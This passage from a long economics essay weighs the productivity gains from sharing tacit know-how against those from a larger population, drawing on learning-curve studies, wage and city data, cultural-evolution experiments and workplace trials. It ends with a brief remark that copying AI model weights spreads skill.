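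This study is the best available attempt to separate the two causes, but its measure of "experience" includes both practice on the job and any other effort that grew with production, such as research on that product. Lafond and his co-authors cite a study of chemicals in which cost was most tightly linked to experience for products that had their own research projects. More machinery could have a similar effect. Lafond and his co-authors also had to estimate how much experience firms had before the war. For aircraft, they assumed that earlier production of each model equalled 20% of its wartime output.

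Wartime contracts may have affected the result in the other direction, since experience might lower costs more in a competitive market. Firms had little immediate reason to cut costs because the government renegotiated contracts to cover their actual costs plus a fair profit. Efficient firms could hope for more orders, but most of industry was already busy, so the government had a limited choice of suppliers. Another study of the period, of Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, found that productivity stopped growing when the company scaled production down, and rejected cumulative output as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond and his co-authors did not find that pattern in their larger collection.

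If experience causes half of the measured effect, a 20% learning rate becomes about 11%, and the exponent b falls from 0.32 to 0.16. Ten times the experience would then raise productivity by 45% instead of 110%. The combined return to a larger economy would fall much less, because research and learning together must account for past growth. With b at 0.16, research accounts for more of that growth, and its return rises to about 0.19. A tenfold expansion of the economy would still eventually raise productivity a little more than twofold, before counting feedback.

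### From one product to a whole economy

The chip estimates can be used to make a rough version of Ho's comparison for a single industry. On average, 18 firms made each type of chip. Suppose the firms are the same size and each learns about 0.3 times as much from a chip made by another firm as from one of its own. If each firm has made one chip, its effective experience is 1 + 0.3 × 17, or 6.1 chips. Perfect sharing would raise this to 18, while ten times as many firms with no change in sharing would raise it to 1 + 0.3 × 179, or 54.7.

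| Change | Productivity if b = 0.32 | Productivity if b = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sharing among 18 firms | 1.42 times | 1.19 times |
| Ten times as many firms, sharing as before | 2.03 times | 1.42 times |
| Both | 2.97 times | 1.72 times |

On these numbers, the larger industry gains more per worker than the industry that shares everything, but the difference is far smaller than tenfold. The result depends on how much firms already learn from one another. If they learned nothing this way, having ten times as many firms would bring no gain per worker, while perfect sharing would multiply each firm's experience by 18.

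The calculation probably overstates the benefit of perfect sharing. It assumes that every lesson from one plant is useful in the others, but some lessons apply only to a particular machine or building. It also treats all firms as equal, but a firm that already makes a quarter of the world's chips has less to learn from the rest. At b = 0.32, its productivity would rise by 27% instead of 42%.

The gain would arrive quickly. In the earlier calculation for a whole economy, a larger population needed decades to outgrow the experience already accumulated. No one has experience making a new chip at first, so once the extra plants are running, ten times as many firms have the advantage throughout the chip's life. The gain in chips would therefore come within three to five years. At the car plant, most of the improvement took eight weeks.

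But neither the table nor the learning curve applies directly to a whole economy. Economists tend to study new products, which improve fastest. The car plant had made its previous models for more than six years, and defects hardly changed in their last year. Most of what an economy produces is familiar, so doubling experience again takes longer and may bring less improvement. Wright's cube-root rule also covers only labour, which is one part of an airframe's cost.

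Know-how can also lose its value when demand changes. Field (2018) argues in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* that the mass production of ships, aircraft and munitions had little relevance for the American economy after 1945, because the country never again needed that mix of goods or faced the same relative costs. Learning brought large gains during the war, but much of what people learned was how to make goods that hardly anyone wanted afterwards.

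Studies of a single product can also understate the benefits of experience, because their time trends include some improvements that come from experience in other industries. A machine-tool maker that learns to make better lathes lowers costs for car makers, whose records show only that costs fell with time. Product studies can therefore miss part of the benefit of a larger economy and of sharing know-how between industries.

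My generous guess is that perfect sharing of production experience would raise output per head in the whole economy by 19% to 42%, and that a tenfold population would raise it by 42% to 103%. Either gain could arrive within a few years for new products and much more slowly for familiar ones. Both would raise the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. People could use the advantage again with each new product, but productivity would keep growing faster only if better products also arrived faster.

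## Wages, firms, cities and trade as measures of what know-how is worth

Factory records show what people learn from making one product. Pay gives a broader idea of what sharing know-how could add, because it reflects every kind of know-how that employers value, from a lawyer's knowledge of a client to a manager's sense of a market. Economists have also compared firms, cities and trading partners, though all of these comparisons reflect other things besides know-how.

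### Pay for long hours

Trammell checks his ranking against the pay of people who work very long hours. Some investment bankers work 80 hours a week. If two people working 40 hours each could do the job equally well, banks could offer 40-hour jobs at half the pay, and many bankers would take them. In practice, Trammell says in Epoch AI's transcript, the 40-hour job pays less than half as much or does not exist. He thinks this is because a project goes better when one person has all its parts in mind. On this view, an 80-hour worker is like two 40-hour workers who share everything they know.

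If sharing know-how added nothing, working 80 hours would pay twice as much as working 40, or less if the worker got tired. If sharing added as much as the extra labour does, pay would double again, to four times as much. Trammell puts the actual ratio between two and four, so the extra labour adds more than the sharing.

Data on lawyers fit this range. Goldin (2014), in *A Grand Gender Convergence*, studied graduates of the University of Michigan Law School. Fifteen years after graduation, those who worked 1% more hours a week earned about 1.34% more a year. At that rate, a lawyer who works twice as long earns 2.5 times as much, or 27% more per hour. After adjusting for career breaks, part-time work and time in the current job, the estimate falls to 1.16%, so doubling the hours brings 2.2 times the pay. Five years after graduation, doubling the hours brought only about 1.7 times the pay.

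Goldin's explanation resembles Trammell's. A lawyer builds up knowledge of a client that takes time to pass on to a colleague, so an hour of work is worth more from someone who is always available. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard economist Claudia Goldin examines the gender wage gap* extends this reasoning to couples, who can earn more if one partner works 80 hours and the other none than if both work 40.

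Pharmacists, by contrast, have already pooled much of this knowledge. Drugs and procedures are now standardised, and computer systems track customers across pharmacies, insurers and doctors, so one pharmacist can take over from another in the middle of serving someone. Pharmacists' pay rises almost in proportion to their hours. The premium for long hours is therefore a guide to the know-how that colleagues have not yet shared. This premium is largely absent from science and technology, where Goldin found that only actuaries' pay rose more than in proportion to hours. Errors in reported hours probably bias these estimates downwards.

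*Nonlinear Occupations and Female Labor Supply Over Time* reports that occupations that pay more per hour for longer hours have employed a growing share of workers over the past four decades, and that their premiums for long hours have risen. If telecommunications had made sharing know-how much easier everywhere, those premiums should have shrunk.

The evidence for the workforce as a whole is less favourable to Trammell's premise. In *Hours and Wages*, Bick, Blandin and Rogerson (2022) used more than half a million survey responses from American men between 1995 and 2007, and found that hourly pay rose with weekly hours up to about 50, then fell. Men who worked 65 hours earned about 10% less per hour than men who worked 40, so 63% more hours brought only about 47% more total pay. Hourly pay fell beyond 45 or 50 hours in every major occupational group.

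Pay rose fastest with hours among men who worked short weeks. Those who worked 40 hours earned over a fifth more per hour than those who worked 30, so their total pay was about 63% higher for a third more time. If pay kept rising at that rate, doubling the hours would multiply pay by about 3.2, still less than four. Goldin fitted a single rate to lawyers with short and long weeks, so part of the lawyers' premium may come from low pay for part-time work instead of high pay for 80-hour weeks.

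Bick and colleagues also estimate that men who work long hours tend to be more productive to begin with. After allowing for this, a man who went from 40 hours to 50 would lose almost 20% of his hourly pay, so his weekly pay would stay about the same. He might gain later, since men who report long hours later have faster wage growth.

None of these figures cleanly measures the value of shared knowledge. Tiredness lowers output in the later hours, which hides some of the benefit of having one person do the work. The figures could also overstate the value, since employers may pay extra because long hours are unpleasant, clients want someone at a particular time, or promotion goes to whoever stays latest.

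Ho objected that sharing know-how across a whole economy might do far more than doubling the hours one person works in a week. Trammell accepted the point and called the hours figure a lower bound, but said it felt to him close to an upper bound, since most jobs draw on separate bodies of knowledge.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose that each doubling of the number of people who share everything raises output per person by the same percentage that doubling hours raises a lawyer's hourly pay. At Goldin's higher estimate, 27%, about 870 people would have to share everything for each to become ten times as productive. At the lower estimate, 12%, about 1.5 million people would have to. A group of 100 would be between 2.1 and 4.8 times as productive per person.

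These numbers are probably far too high, because a lawyer who works a second 40 hours learns more about the same cases, all of it relevant, whereas most of what a hundredth stranger knows would be useless. But they show that pooling knowledge with everyone could bring a large gain even if pooling with one person brings a small one. Which of Ho and Trammell is right depends on how many people know something useful for any given job.

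### What workers learn from experience and from one another

Trammell says elsewhere in the conversation that age predicts pay better than education, race or gender does, and takes this as a sign that people build up a lot of tacit knowledge over their lives. Pooling that knowledge would let a newcomer start with what now takes decades to learn.

*Learning by Working in Big Cities* (De la Roca and Puga, 2017) estimates how much experience raises earnings, using the tax and social security records of about 157,000 Spanish men. Outside the five largest cities, a first year of work experience raised earnings by about 9%, and ten years multiplied them by about 2.2. In a workforce whose experience is spread evenly between zero and 25 years, average output would rise by nearly 80% if sharing know-how made every worker as productive as one with 25 years' experience, and if pay matched productivity.

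That figure is generous, since pay also rises with age for reasons that sharing know-how would not reproduce. People move to jobs that suit them better, and some employers reward seniority for its own sake. Some of the best-paid posts are also scarce, and making every clerk as knowledgeable as the department head would not create more departments to run. The estimate also relies heavily on men who spent part of the period out of work. A man who worked throughout gained a year of experience every year, which makes the effect of experience hard to separate from the effect of time. Men with gaps in employment may have earned less for reasons unrelated to what they knew.

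Some of this know-how already passes between colleagues. Jarosch, Oberfield and Rossi-Hansberg (2021), in *Learning from Coworkers*, used German records covering everyone employed at a sample of workplaces between 1999 and 2009. They compared workers who had the same pay, age, education and occupation but whose teammates earned different amounts. Workers whose teammates earned 10% more had about 2% higher pay themselves ten years later. (The paper describes the effect as 21% for a doubling of teammates' pay, but its estimate, which relates percentage changes, implies about 16%.)

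Raising the pay of better-paid teammates had about three times the effect, after ten years, of raising the pay of worse-paid teammates by the same percentage. The pattern also held for workers who changed workplace and for those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, so it can't be explained only by successful employers sharing their profits. Employers may still have placed promising people with good ones.

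Jarosch and his co-authors then estimated what this learning is worth. In their model, workers accept lower wages in return for the chance to learn from colleagues, and this learning makes up 4% to 9% of their total compensation. Coworkers would learn almost twice as much from each other if employers grouped them at random, because people now tend to work with others who know about as much as they do. Employers presumably have good reasons for this, and random teams would produce less while their members were learning. Perfect sharing would avoid that trade-off, since people could learn from experts without working beside them.

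The 4% to 9% is the value of what people learn from colleagues today, when they learn slowly and from only a few of them. We can infer little from it about how much know-how remains unshared.

### Productivity gaps between factories

Know-how that firms don't share should show up as productivity differences between firms that make the same things. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that, within narrowly defined American industries, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity produced on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th percentile. In China and India, the average ratio was more than five to one.

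These ratios give a rough bound on what copying the best practice could add. If all factories are the same size and their productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1.92 puts the 90th-percentile factory 34% above the average. Raising every factory below that level up to it, while leaving the top tenth unchanged, would increase the industry's output by 36% with no extra inputs. In a textbook economy where capital earns a third of income, the extra investment that follows would eventually bring the gain to nearly 60%.

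Much of the productivity gap between factories comes from things other than know-how. Economists measure productivity as whatever output the recorded inputs don't explain, so better materials, more capable staff and an established brand can all look like superior methods. Most records also give a factory's sales rather than the number of goods it made, so a factory that charges more because it has few local competitors can appear more efficient. Luck matters too. A factory's productivity in one year has a correlation of only 0.6 to 0.8 with its productivity the year before, and at 0.7 it would keep about a sixth of its lead after five years. A lead based on secret know-how should last longer, unless rivals were already copying it.

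If know-how explains half of the gap on the logarithmic scale, bringing every factory up to the 90th percentile would raise output by 17% instead of 36%. The gain would be smaller still if the best factories already made most of the output. However, using sales figures biases the estimate downward, because efficient factories tend to charge less and their sales understate how much more they make.

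For China and India, the same calculation with a ratio of five gives a gain of about 90% if know-how explains the whole gap. These larger gaps matter because Ho's question was about all of humanity. But poorer countries may also have trouble moving workers and capital to their better firms, and sharing know-how would not solve that by itself.

The calculation assumes that a factory can at most copy one better factory. Pooling knowledge might let it take the best purchasing methods from one factory, the best maintenance from another and the best scheduling from a third. If productivity were the product of ten equally important practices that varied independently, a factory with the 90th-percentile version of each would produce 2.7 times the American average. Well-run factories are probably good at many things at once, which would reduce this figure. Still, combining what different people know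 could exceed the 36% bound on copying.

### What larger cities add

A population ten times larger has a different benefit. Even without new technology, more people in one place can specialise more, find jobs that suit them better and learn from more colleagues. Economists call these gains agglomeration economies and usually measure them by comparing cities.

Donovan, de Graaff and colleagues (2021), in *Unravelling urban advantages*, combined 6,684 estimates from 295 studies. For their preferred type of study, a city with 1% more people is between 0.027% and 0.064% more productive. A city ten times larger would therefore produce between 6% and 16% more per person. In Norway, Hildegunn Stokke found an effect of 0.026%, just below this range. The effect was larger in industries that rely more on intangible capital, such as software and designs, as one would expect if cities help people share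 know-how.

De la Roca and Puga separated the gain a worker gets on arriving in a larger city from the gain that builds up over time. A city ten times larger pays about 5% more at first and about 12% more after nearly eight years. A man who starts work in Madrid earns 9% more than a similar man in Santiago de Compostela, a city of median size. After ten years, the difference is 36%.

Workers who later moved from Madrid or Barcelona to smaller places kept the extra value of the experience they had gained. They should have lost that advantage if it had come only from big cities' better equipment, transport or customers. Workers in large cities also did not start out noticeably more able than others in the same broad skill group, so cities probably do not just attract people who would have done well anywhere. This is good evidence that people learn valuable know-how by working in large cities,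 though the records do not show whether they learned it from other people or from more demanding work.

Other parts of the city premium have little to do with know-how. Bhalothia, Engelstad and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Value of Cities*, found that cities with high pay premiums place more of their workers in high-paying firms. Some of the benefit of cities therefore overlaps with the productivity gaps between firms, and adding the two would count the overlap twice.

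The effect of cities on a whole country's output also seems small. In *Are Big Cities Important for Economic Growth?*, Turner and Weil (2025) estimated how much lower American output would have been in 2010 if no city had been allowed to have more than a million people after 1900. The 27 largest metropolitan areas had 47% of the population in 2010 and produced 54% of output and 65% of patents. But without large cities, the same people would have lived and worked somewhere else, so Turner and Weil counted only the loss from their being less concentrated. They estimated that less efficient production, together with the accumulated effect of 110 years of slower invention, would have made output in 2010 only 8% lower. A revised version of the paper, which also allows for people learning more in large cities, gives the same result.

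This thought experiment divides a fixed number of people among smaller cities, whereas Ho's has ten times as many people in total. New technology spreads throughout the country, so comparing Madrid with Santiago leaves out every invention that both cities use. The city estimates therefore measure a separate and much smaller benefit, which comes from putting people close together. They do not contradict the research records, which imply that ten times as many people would eventually roughly double the level of technology. Adding the two benefits in full would count some gains from larger cities twice, because American productivity growth since 1948 already includes them.

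A population ten times as large would not necessarily bring even that benefit, because people might build ten times as many cities of the present size rather than larger ones.

### Trade and unused specialisation

Trade is another way to measure the benefits of size. If doubling an economy's inputs only doubled its output, two countries with similar resources and skills would have little reason to trade, because each could make everything for itself on a smaller scale. Any gains from trade between them must therefore come largely from the finer specialisation that a bigger market allows. Trammell puts the gains from trade between the United States and Canada at "maybe a few percent of GDP".

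The United States has more than eight times Canada's population, so free trade gives Canadian firms access to a market roughly nine times the size of their own. This makes the two countries a convenient test of Ho's question. If free trade raised Canadian output by 5%, a market ten times larger would be worth about as much as the immediate gain from a city ten times larger.

The comparison is loose. Trammell was recalling typical estimates, named no study and did not say whose GDP the figure referred to. Trade does not fully merge two economies, since most Canadians cannot work in the United States and many services have to be produced locally. Cutting off trade also would not undo all the benefits of having a large neighbour, because ideas spread across the border even when goods do not. A sudden break would cost more at first than the long-run figure implies, because firms would have to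 rebuild their supply chains.

Trammell suspects that the small estimates from cities and trade understate the long-run returns to size. Going from a self-sufficient household to a small modern city brings enormous gains from specialisation, but the usual estimates imply that further increases in size add little. Trammell finds it suspicious that the gains would run out at about the size people have already reached. A larger population may have to invent new roles before it can fill them, just as the natural philosophers could not become molecular biologists until someone developed the field. If people from small towns moved into one big city, they would at first have many ordinary barbers and diners, and specialised ones would appear only gradually.

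Population and cities grew very fast over the last century, so on this view the world has built up a large unused capacity for specialisation. Trammell expects that if the population stopped growing, people would go on creating new specialisms and moving to the largest cities, and the benefits of size would keep increasing.

Patents provide some support for this. In Turner and Weil's data, an American city ten times larger than another typically had about 1.3 times as many patents per person in 1900, 2.2 times as many in 1950 and 2.6 times as many in 2010. This could have happened because inventors were slowly finding ways to use the advantages of large cities, or because highly educated people had increasingly moved there for other reasons.

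The evidence on productivity gives Trammell's view less support. Donovan and colleagues found that the estimated productivity benefits of city size rose between 1980 and 2000, then fell. In manufacturing, they fell throughout the six decades of data. If firms were still learning to use the scale they already had, the benefits should have kept rising. Congestion, cheaper freight and better communications may have hidden the gain. But the last two also suggest a simpler reason for the decline, which is that a small city does not need its own specialists if it can buy from specialists elsewhere.

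Better evidence would come from places where the population has stopped growing. If the view is right, occupations there should keep splitting into narrower ones, and the productivity advantage of larger cities should keep widening. Cities that have long been large should also outperform equally large cities that grew recently. If neither is true, the unused capacity probably does not exist.

Even if the effect exists, it isn't clearly a point in favour of a larger population. A population of eight billion that has not yet developed all the specialisms it could support would gain little at first from growing to 80 billion. Becker and Murphy argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits how far people divide their work, so pooling tacit knowledge could help the existing population use the capacity it already has.

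The gaps between factories suggest that pooling know-how would raise output per head by about 17% to 36% in rich countries, and perhaps by up to 90% where the gaps are wider. Combining the best of many people's methods could add more, though no one has measured how much. The gain could arrive within a few years, as fast as firms could reorganise to use what their workers suddenly knew. Making cities ten times larger would add 6% to 16%. More than half of that would build up over about eight years as workers learn, and any gain from new specialisms would take decades. Each gain would come only once, unless permanent sharing or a steady supply of new roles also made further discoveries easier.

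## Experiments that enlarged groups or shared their know-how

Comparisons of workers, factories and cities can only suggest what a larger population or better sharing of know-how would add. Experimenters can deliberately change the size of a group or how much its members share. Psychologists and anthropologists have enlarged small groups in the laboratory, and economists have arranged for workers and managers to learn from people who did the same job better.

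No experiment has made a whole population ten times larger. Most of the laboratory studies also gave members of larger groups more people to learn from, so they changed both options in Ho's choice at once.

### More people to learn from

Much of the laboratory work tests a model that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published in 2004. Henrich wanted to explain why Tasmanians apparently lost bone tools and warm clothing after rising seas cut them off from Australia, though archaeologists dispute this account. In the model, as Derex and Mesoudi (2020) explain in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most learners end up worse than that person, because copying loses something, but a few end up better through luck or experiment. On average, the skill of the best person changes in each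 generation by

spread × (0.577 + ln N) − loss

Here N is the number of learners, the loss is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, and the spread is how much learners' results vary. A large group improves because someone in it will probably surpass the person they copied, while a small group gradually loses skill.

The formula puts Ho's two options in the same units. Ten times as many learners add 2.3 times the spread to each generation's progress, while perfect copying adds back everything lost in copying. Perfect copying therefore adds more for any skill that a group of six would gradually lose. Derex and Mesoudi illustrate the model with a skill that 20 people lose and 100 people improve. For that to happen on average, the loss must be 3.6 to 5.2 times the spread, so perfect copying adds roughly 1.5 to 2.25 times as much as a tenfold increase in learners.

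Either change speeds up progress permanently in this model, but only because improvement never gets harder. The model's assumptions also favor the larger population, since every learner can already find and copy the best person anywhere.

In 2013 Maxime Derex and three colleagues tested the effect of group size with 366 male students, who earned points and eventually money by making virtual arrowheads or fishing nets. Nets were worth more but were harder to make. The students watched demonstrations of both and then worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After each trial they could see the other members' scores and study how one of them had made the item. Only the groups of 8 and 16 improved the arrowhead and kept the net's design from getting worse, according to Kempe and Mesoudi's 2014 paper *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*.

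*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) objected that this reanalysis assumed group members acted independently, and offered a different calculation. If someone playing alone had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end, a whole group of n people would give up on nets with probability 0.8^n.

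| Group size | Number of groups | Groups with no net-makers at the end | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 (8%) | 3% |

The match is close, so larger groups seem to have kept the harder skill mainly because more people were trying it. Each member of a larger group was slightly more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 80% is an estimate, since nobody played alone. The results for pairs imply 73%, and at that rate we would expect between four and five of the 36 larger groups to have no net-makers, but eight had none. The experiment is decent evidence that larger groups protect know-how from being lost, but weak evidence that they make each member more productive. A population of eight billion is already fairly safe from forgetting how to make things,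 so growing to 80 billion would add little protection.

In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) let each learner see the work of either one or five models (people from the previous generation). Over ten laboratory generations, learners with five models got steadily better at using a difficult image-editing program, while learners with one model did not improve. A second experiment began with people trained as experts in tying a complicated knot, and the skill faded faster among learners with one model. In the last generation of both experiments, every learner with five models did better than every learner with one.

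Kempe and Mesoudi note that most of the learners with five models copied the best one, so they benefited from a better choice of teacher. To test whether people could also combine what several others knew, Kempe and Mesoudi gave 80 students 12 minutes each to work on a 100-piece jigsaw without a picture of the finished puzzle. Each student could look at either one or three unfinished puzzles from the previous generation. Over four generations, the number of pieces students connected rose only among those who saw three. Jigsaws suit this kind of learning unusually well, because pieces that fit together in one person's puzzle fit together in everyone's.

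### Too much to copy

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to fold paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Students after the first generation studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation, spent 90 seconds on each, and then had five minutes to fold their own. For comparison, 31 other students worked alone and folded a plane eight times.

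| What each student studied | Number of chains | Change in flight distance over eight generations |
|---|---|---|
| Their own last plane | 31 | +1.38 m |
| One other person's plane | 16 | +1.21 m |
| Two other people's planes | 8 | +0.22 m |
| Four other people's planes | 8 | −0.23 m |

The larger groups started with better planes and more variety, yet they made no measurable progress. In every group, students copied the better-flying planes more closely than the others, but students who had seen more planes copied all of them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suspect that four designs were too many to keep in mind at once. The designs also do not combine well. Kempe and Mesoudi point out, about an earlier version of the task, that putting the nose of one good plane with the wings of another may make a bad plane.

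Derex and Mesoudi object that the students could not choose whom to learn from and had to study every plane in random order, whereas the learners in Henrich's model learn directly from the best person. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as a refutation of Henrich, and Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that found a benefit from larger groups and two that did not. But the problem Fay and colleagues identified would remain even if people shared everything they knew. Ho's link between minds would remove the copying errors, but people would still need to work out which of a billion ways of doing something was right for them.

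### Asking a colleague

The clearest workplace evidence on pooling know-how comes from a call centre whose agents sell television, phone and internet services. The company assigns calls at random, so agents in the same division get the same mix of customers. Even so, agents at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than those at the 25th. In summer 2017, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues gave 653 agents randomly chosen partners for four weeks (*Workplace Knowledge Flows*, 2020). Some pairs received worksheets that prompted them to discuss difficult calls and write down each other's advice, with a free lunch later in the week for those who did. Other pairs received bonuses for raising their joint sales.

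| Treatment | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Twenty weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 24% higher | 18% to 21% higher |
| Bonuses | 13% higher | No clear difference |
| Meetings and bonuses | About the same as meetings alone | 18% to 21% higher |

The version published later that year puts the average gain from meetings at more than 15%, also lasting at least 20 weeks.

This result is persuasive because the agents who had talked to each other kept selling more, whereas bonuses made people work harder only until the bonuses stopped. Weak agents with strong partners gained the most, and their partners' own sales held steady. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as how to pitch a bundle or handle a failed credit check, and agents who had recorded such advice had the largest lasting gains. Agents already knew who the best sellers were and expected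 their help to be useful, but embarrassment had apparently stopped them from asking. One agent mentioned an "intimidation factor". Much of this know-how was relational in Collins's terms, meaning that it had stayed tacit only because nobody had asked for it.

By the same rough calculation as for American factories, these figures imply that raising every agent below the 90th percentile to that level would increase revenue by about 41%. Four weeks of short meetings with one or a few partners achieved nearly half of that increase. Some of the gap between agents must reflect talent, so the meetings may have achieved a larger share of the gain possible from sharing know-how.

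### Bringing know-how to firms

Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists who measured the falling productivity of research, ran a trial with several colleagues in weaving mills near Mumbai and described it in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). They gave 14 randomly chosen plants five months of free help from consultants, who first diagnosed each plant's problems and then helped managers adopt routine practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on schedule and tracking stock. Six comparison plants received only the diagnosis. Productivity in the plants that got the full help rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants.

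Factories elsewhere had used these methods for decades, and any owner could have read about them. Bloom and his co-authors concluded that many owners had not heard of the methods or doubted that they would be profitable. People who knew how to apply the methods changed the plants within months, after written knowledge had not had much effect for years.

Bloom and three colleagues returned to the plants about nine years after the trial. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020) reports that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time, but were still clearly better run than the comparison plants. The practices had spread to other plants with the same owners, but hardly at all to other firms. A good deal of learning seems to have passed between competitors among American shipyards and chip makers,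 so the Indian result suggests that such spillovers depend on firms' ability to notice and use what others know.

Unlike either trial, Michela Giorcelli's *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (2019) compares know-how with something else that a growing economy might add, in this case machines. It studies a programme under the Marshall Plan, the American aid scheme for Western Europe after the Second World War. Between 1952 and 1958 the programme sent European managers to study American companies and helped other firms obtain advanced American machines. An unexpected budget cut kept many eligible Italian firms out, which gave Giorcelli a comparison group. Firms that had sent managers were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and productivity remained higher for at least 15 years. Firms that received machines also improved, but the effect was short-lived.

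A natural explanation is that machines wear out or become outdated, while a manager who has learned to run a factory well will choose better machines next time. Ho's larger population needs ten times the equipment to produce ten times as much, and the results from the Italian firms suggest that equipment is easier to match than know-how. But Italian firms in the 1950s were far behind American ones, and today's best-run companies have no country ahead of them to learn from.

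### From one firm to an economy

Some of a single firm's gain comes at other firms' expense. If a better salesperson persuades a household to switch from another supplier, the company's revenue rises but the economy produces no more. The same applies to part of the Italian firms' sales. Productivity gains from fewer defects in an Indian mill do not have this problem, because the mill gets more cloth from the same yarn and labour.

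The trials also favour pooling because someone had already picked out the relevant know-how. The call-centre agents learned from people who sold the same products to the same customers, and the mill owners got free help from consultants who knew textiles. Trammell's doubt was about everything else that people know, and no experiment has tested sharing know-how between unrelated occupations, such as dentistry and sales. However, four weeks of conversation with a colleague conveys far less than all of their tacit knowledge, so the trials could understate what perfect sharing within an occupation would do.

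There is no equivalent workplace evidence on the effects of a larger population. The laboratory groups had at most 16 members, and a population of eight billion may already have the benefits seen in enlarging such small groups. In Henrich's formula, progress depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from 8 billion people to 80 billion adds as much as going from 8 to 80. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025) simulates a population where everyone can learn from everyone else, and know-how there also rises with the logarithm of population. Under this relationship, the gain in know-how from adding people is small compared with what people already know, and it shrinks each time the same number of people is added.

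### Fast sharing and independent search

All the workplace trials spread existing methods. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether sharing also helps people find new ones. They kept group size fixed and varied only how much people shared, so theirs is the cleanest laboratory test of pooling.

The researchers divided 144 students into 24 groups of six. Each student had 72 trials, of about half a minute each, to develop a virtual medicine by mixing three ingredients at a time. Certain mixtures unlocked new ingredients. Two lines of development, A and B, were equally good at first, and each had three steps. Further progress then required the third ingredient from both lines.

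In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures and scores after every trial. The other groups worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 trials. After that, members occasionally visited another pair for a few trials.

| Found by the group | Full sharing | Separate pairs with visits |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient of line A | 50% | 92% |
| Third ingredient of line B | 33% | 67% |
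| Both | 0% | 58% |

The groups that shared everything scored higher at first. But when one member found something good, the others usually adopted it within two trials, and then nobody had a reason to return to the less developed line. On average, these groups reached their best mixture after 35 trials and made no further progress in the remaining 37. The separate pairs were slower, but many had developed different lines by the time the visits began, and every group that found both ingredients went on to combine them. With 12 groups on each side, a gap of seven to none would occur by chance only about once in 200 experiments.

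Derex and Boyd's result depends heavily on the design of their game, in which players could advance only by combining the two lines. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, better-connected groups did better at searching a map for its highest point. One lucky jump could take a player anywhere on that map, so a group that had settled on a mediocre spot could still find a better one. Full sharing is a handicap when each discovery depends on earlier ones and the early choices look equally promising, which is true of much, but not all, technology.

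The players' incentives made the problem worse. Derex and Boyd paid each student for their own score and did not let them talk, so a player who explored the neglected line lost money and could not ask anyone to share the work. A real research team that shared all its knowledge could assign half its members to line B. Shared knowledge might even help, because people could see which approaches nobody had tried. The danger comes from everyone copying the current leader. Researchers can choose not to do this, but markets and funding agencies often reward copying.

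Knowledge in the game was also easy to pass on, since players could see how to make any ingredient with a click, and no group could forget one. Derex and Mesoudi suggest that hard-to-learn skills may need dense networks with many teachers, because occasional visits would not be enough to pass them on. Tacit knowledge is an obvious example. People in today's economy may therefore share tacit skills too little, and the loss of variety would become a problem only once sharing was easy.

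In most simulations, an intermediate level of contact between groups works best. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, found that know-how accumulated fastest when a population was partly fragmented, and average payoffs in the 2025 simulation also peaked at an intermediate number of connections. With too little contact, groups lose skills or never hear of good ideas, and with too much they all end up doing the same thing. Derex and Boyd (2015) ran an experiment with people and computer-controlled learners in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, and populations that were both large and partly connected produced the most complex inventions.

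Larger groups are more likely to try different approaches, an advantage that sharing cannot replace. If three separate pairs each pick line A or B at random, they all pick the same one a quarter of the time, and this happened in three of Derex and Boyd's 12 groups. Thirty pairs would almost never do so. The advantage is greater for ideas that few people would try. If each pair has only a 5% chance of trying some approach, at least one of three pairs will try it 14% of the time, compared with 79% for thirty pairs. But a population ten times larger gets this benefit only if its members do not all follow the same leader.

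Sharing all know-how once is much safer than sharing it permanently. People in different firms, countries and professions have developed their own methods over generations, much as the pairs did in their first 36 trials, and pooling those methods would bring a burst of new combinations. Derex and Mesoudi expect contact between long-separated groups to have this effect. If the sharing continued, the differences that made those combinations possible could gradually disappear, and later discoveries might slow down.

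The trials imply that sharing know-how among people who do similar work raises output per head by about 15% to 25%, within weeks in a call centre and within a year in a factory. This is a one-time rise in the level of output, and part of it fades unless someone keeps the new practices going. The experiments provide no comparable percentage for a population ten times as large. A larger population would most likely speed up discovery by making more independent attempts, but laboratory groups of six or 16 people are too small to show how much faster that would make an economy grow.

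## How observed AI systems acquire and share know-how

In the workplace trials, people had to pass know-how to one another through conversation or demonstration. An AI model's know-how is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its owner can load the same weights onto one computer or a million. Every copy starts with everything the model learned in training. Adding AI workers therefore also spreads the copied model's skill, so Ho's two options are no longer alternatives.

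### Copying as a form of pooling

The five people in the earlier example produce 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4 units a day, or 10 in all. Ten such groups would produce 100 units, while fifty copies of the best worker would produce 200. Replication multiplies output by ten and pooling doubles it again, but the owner gets both gains by deciding to copy the best worker.

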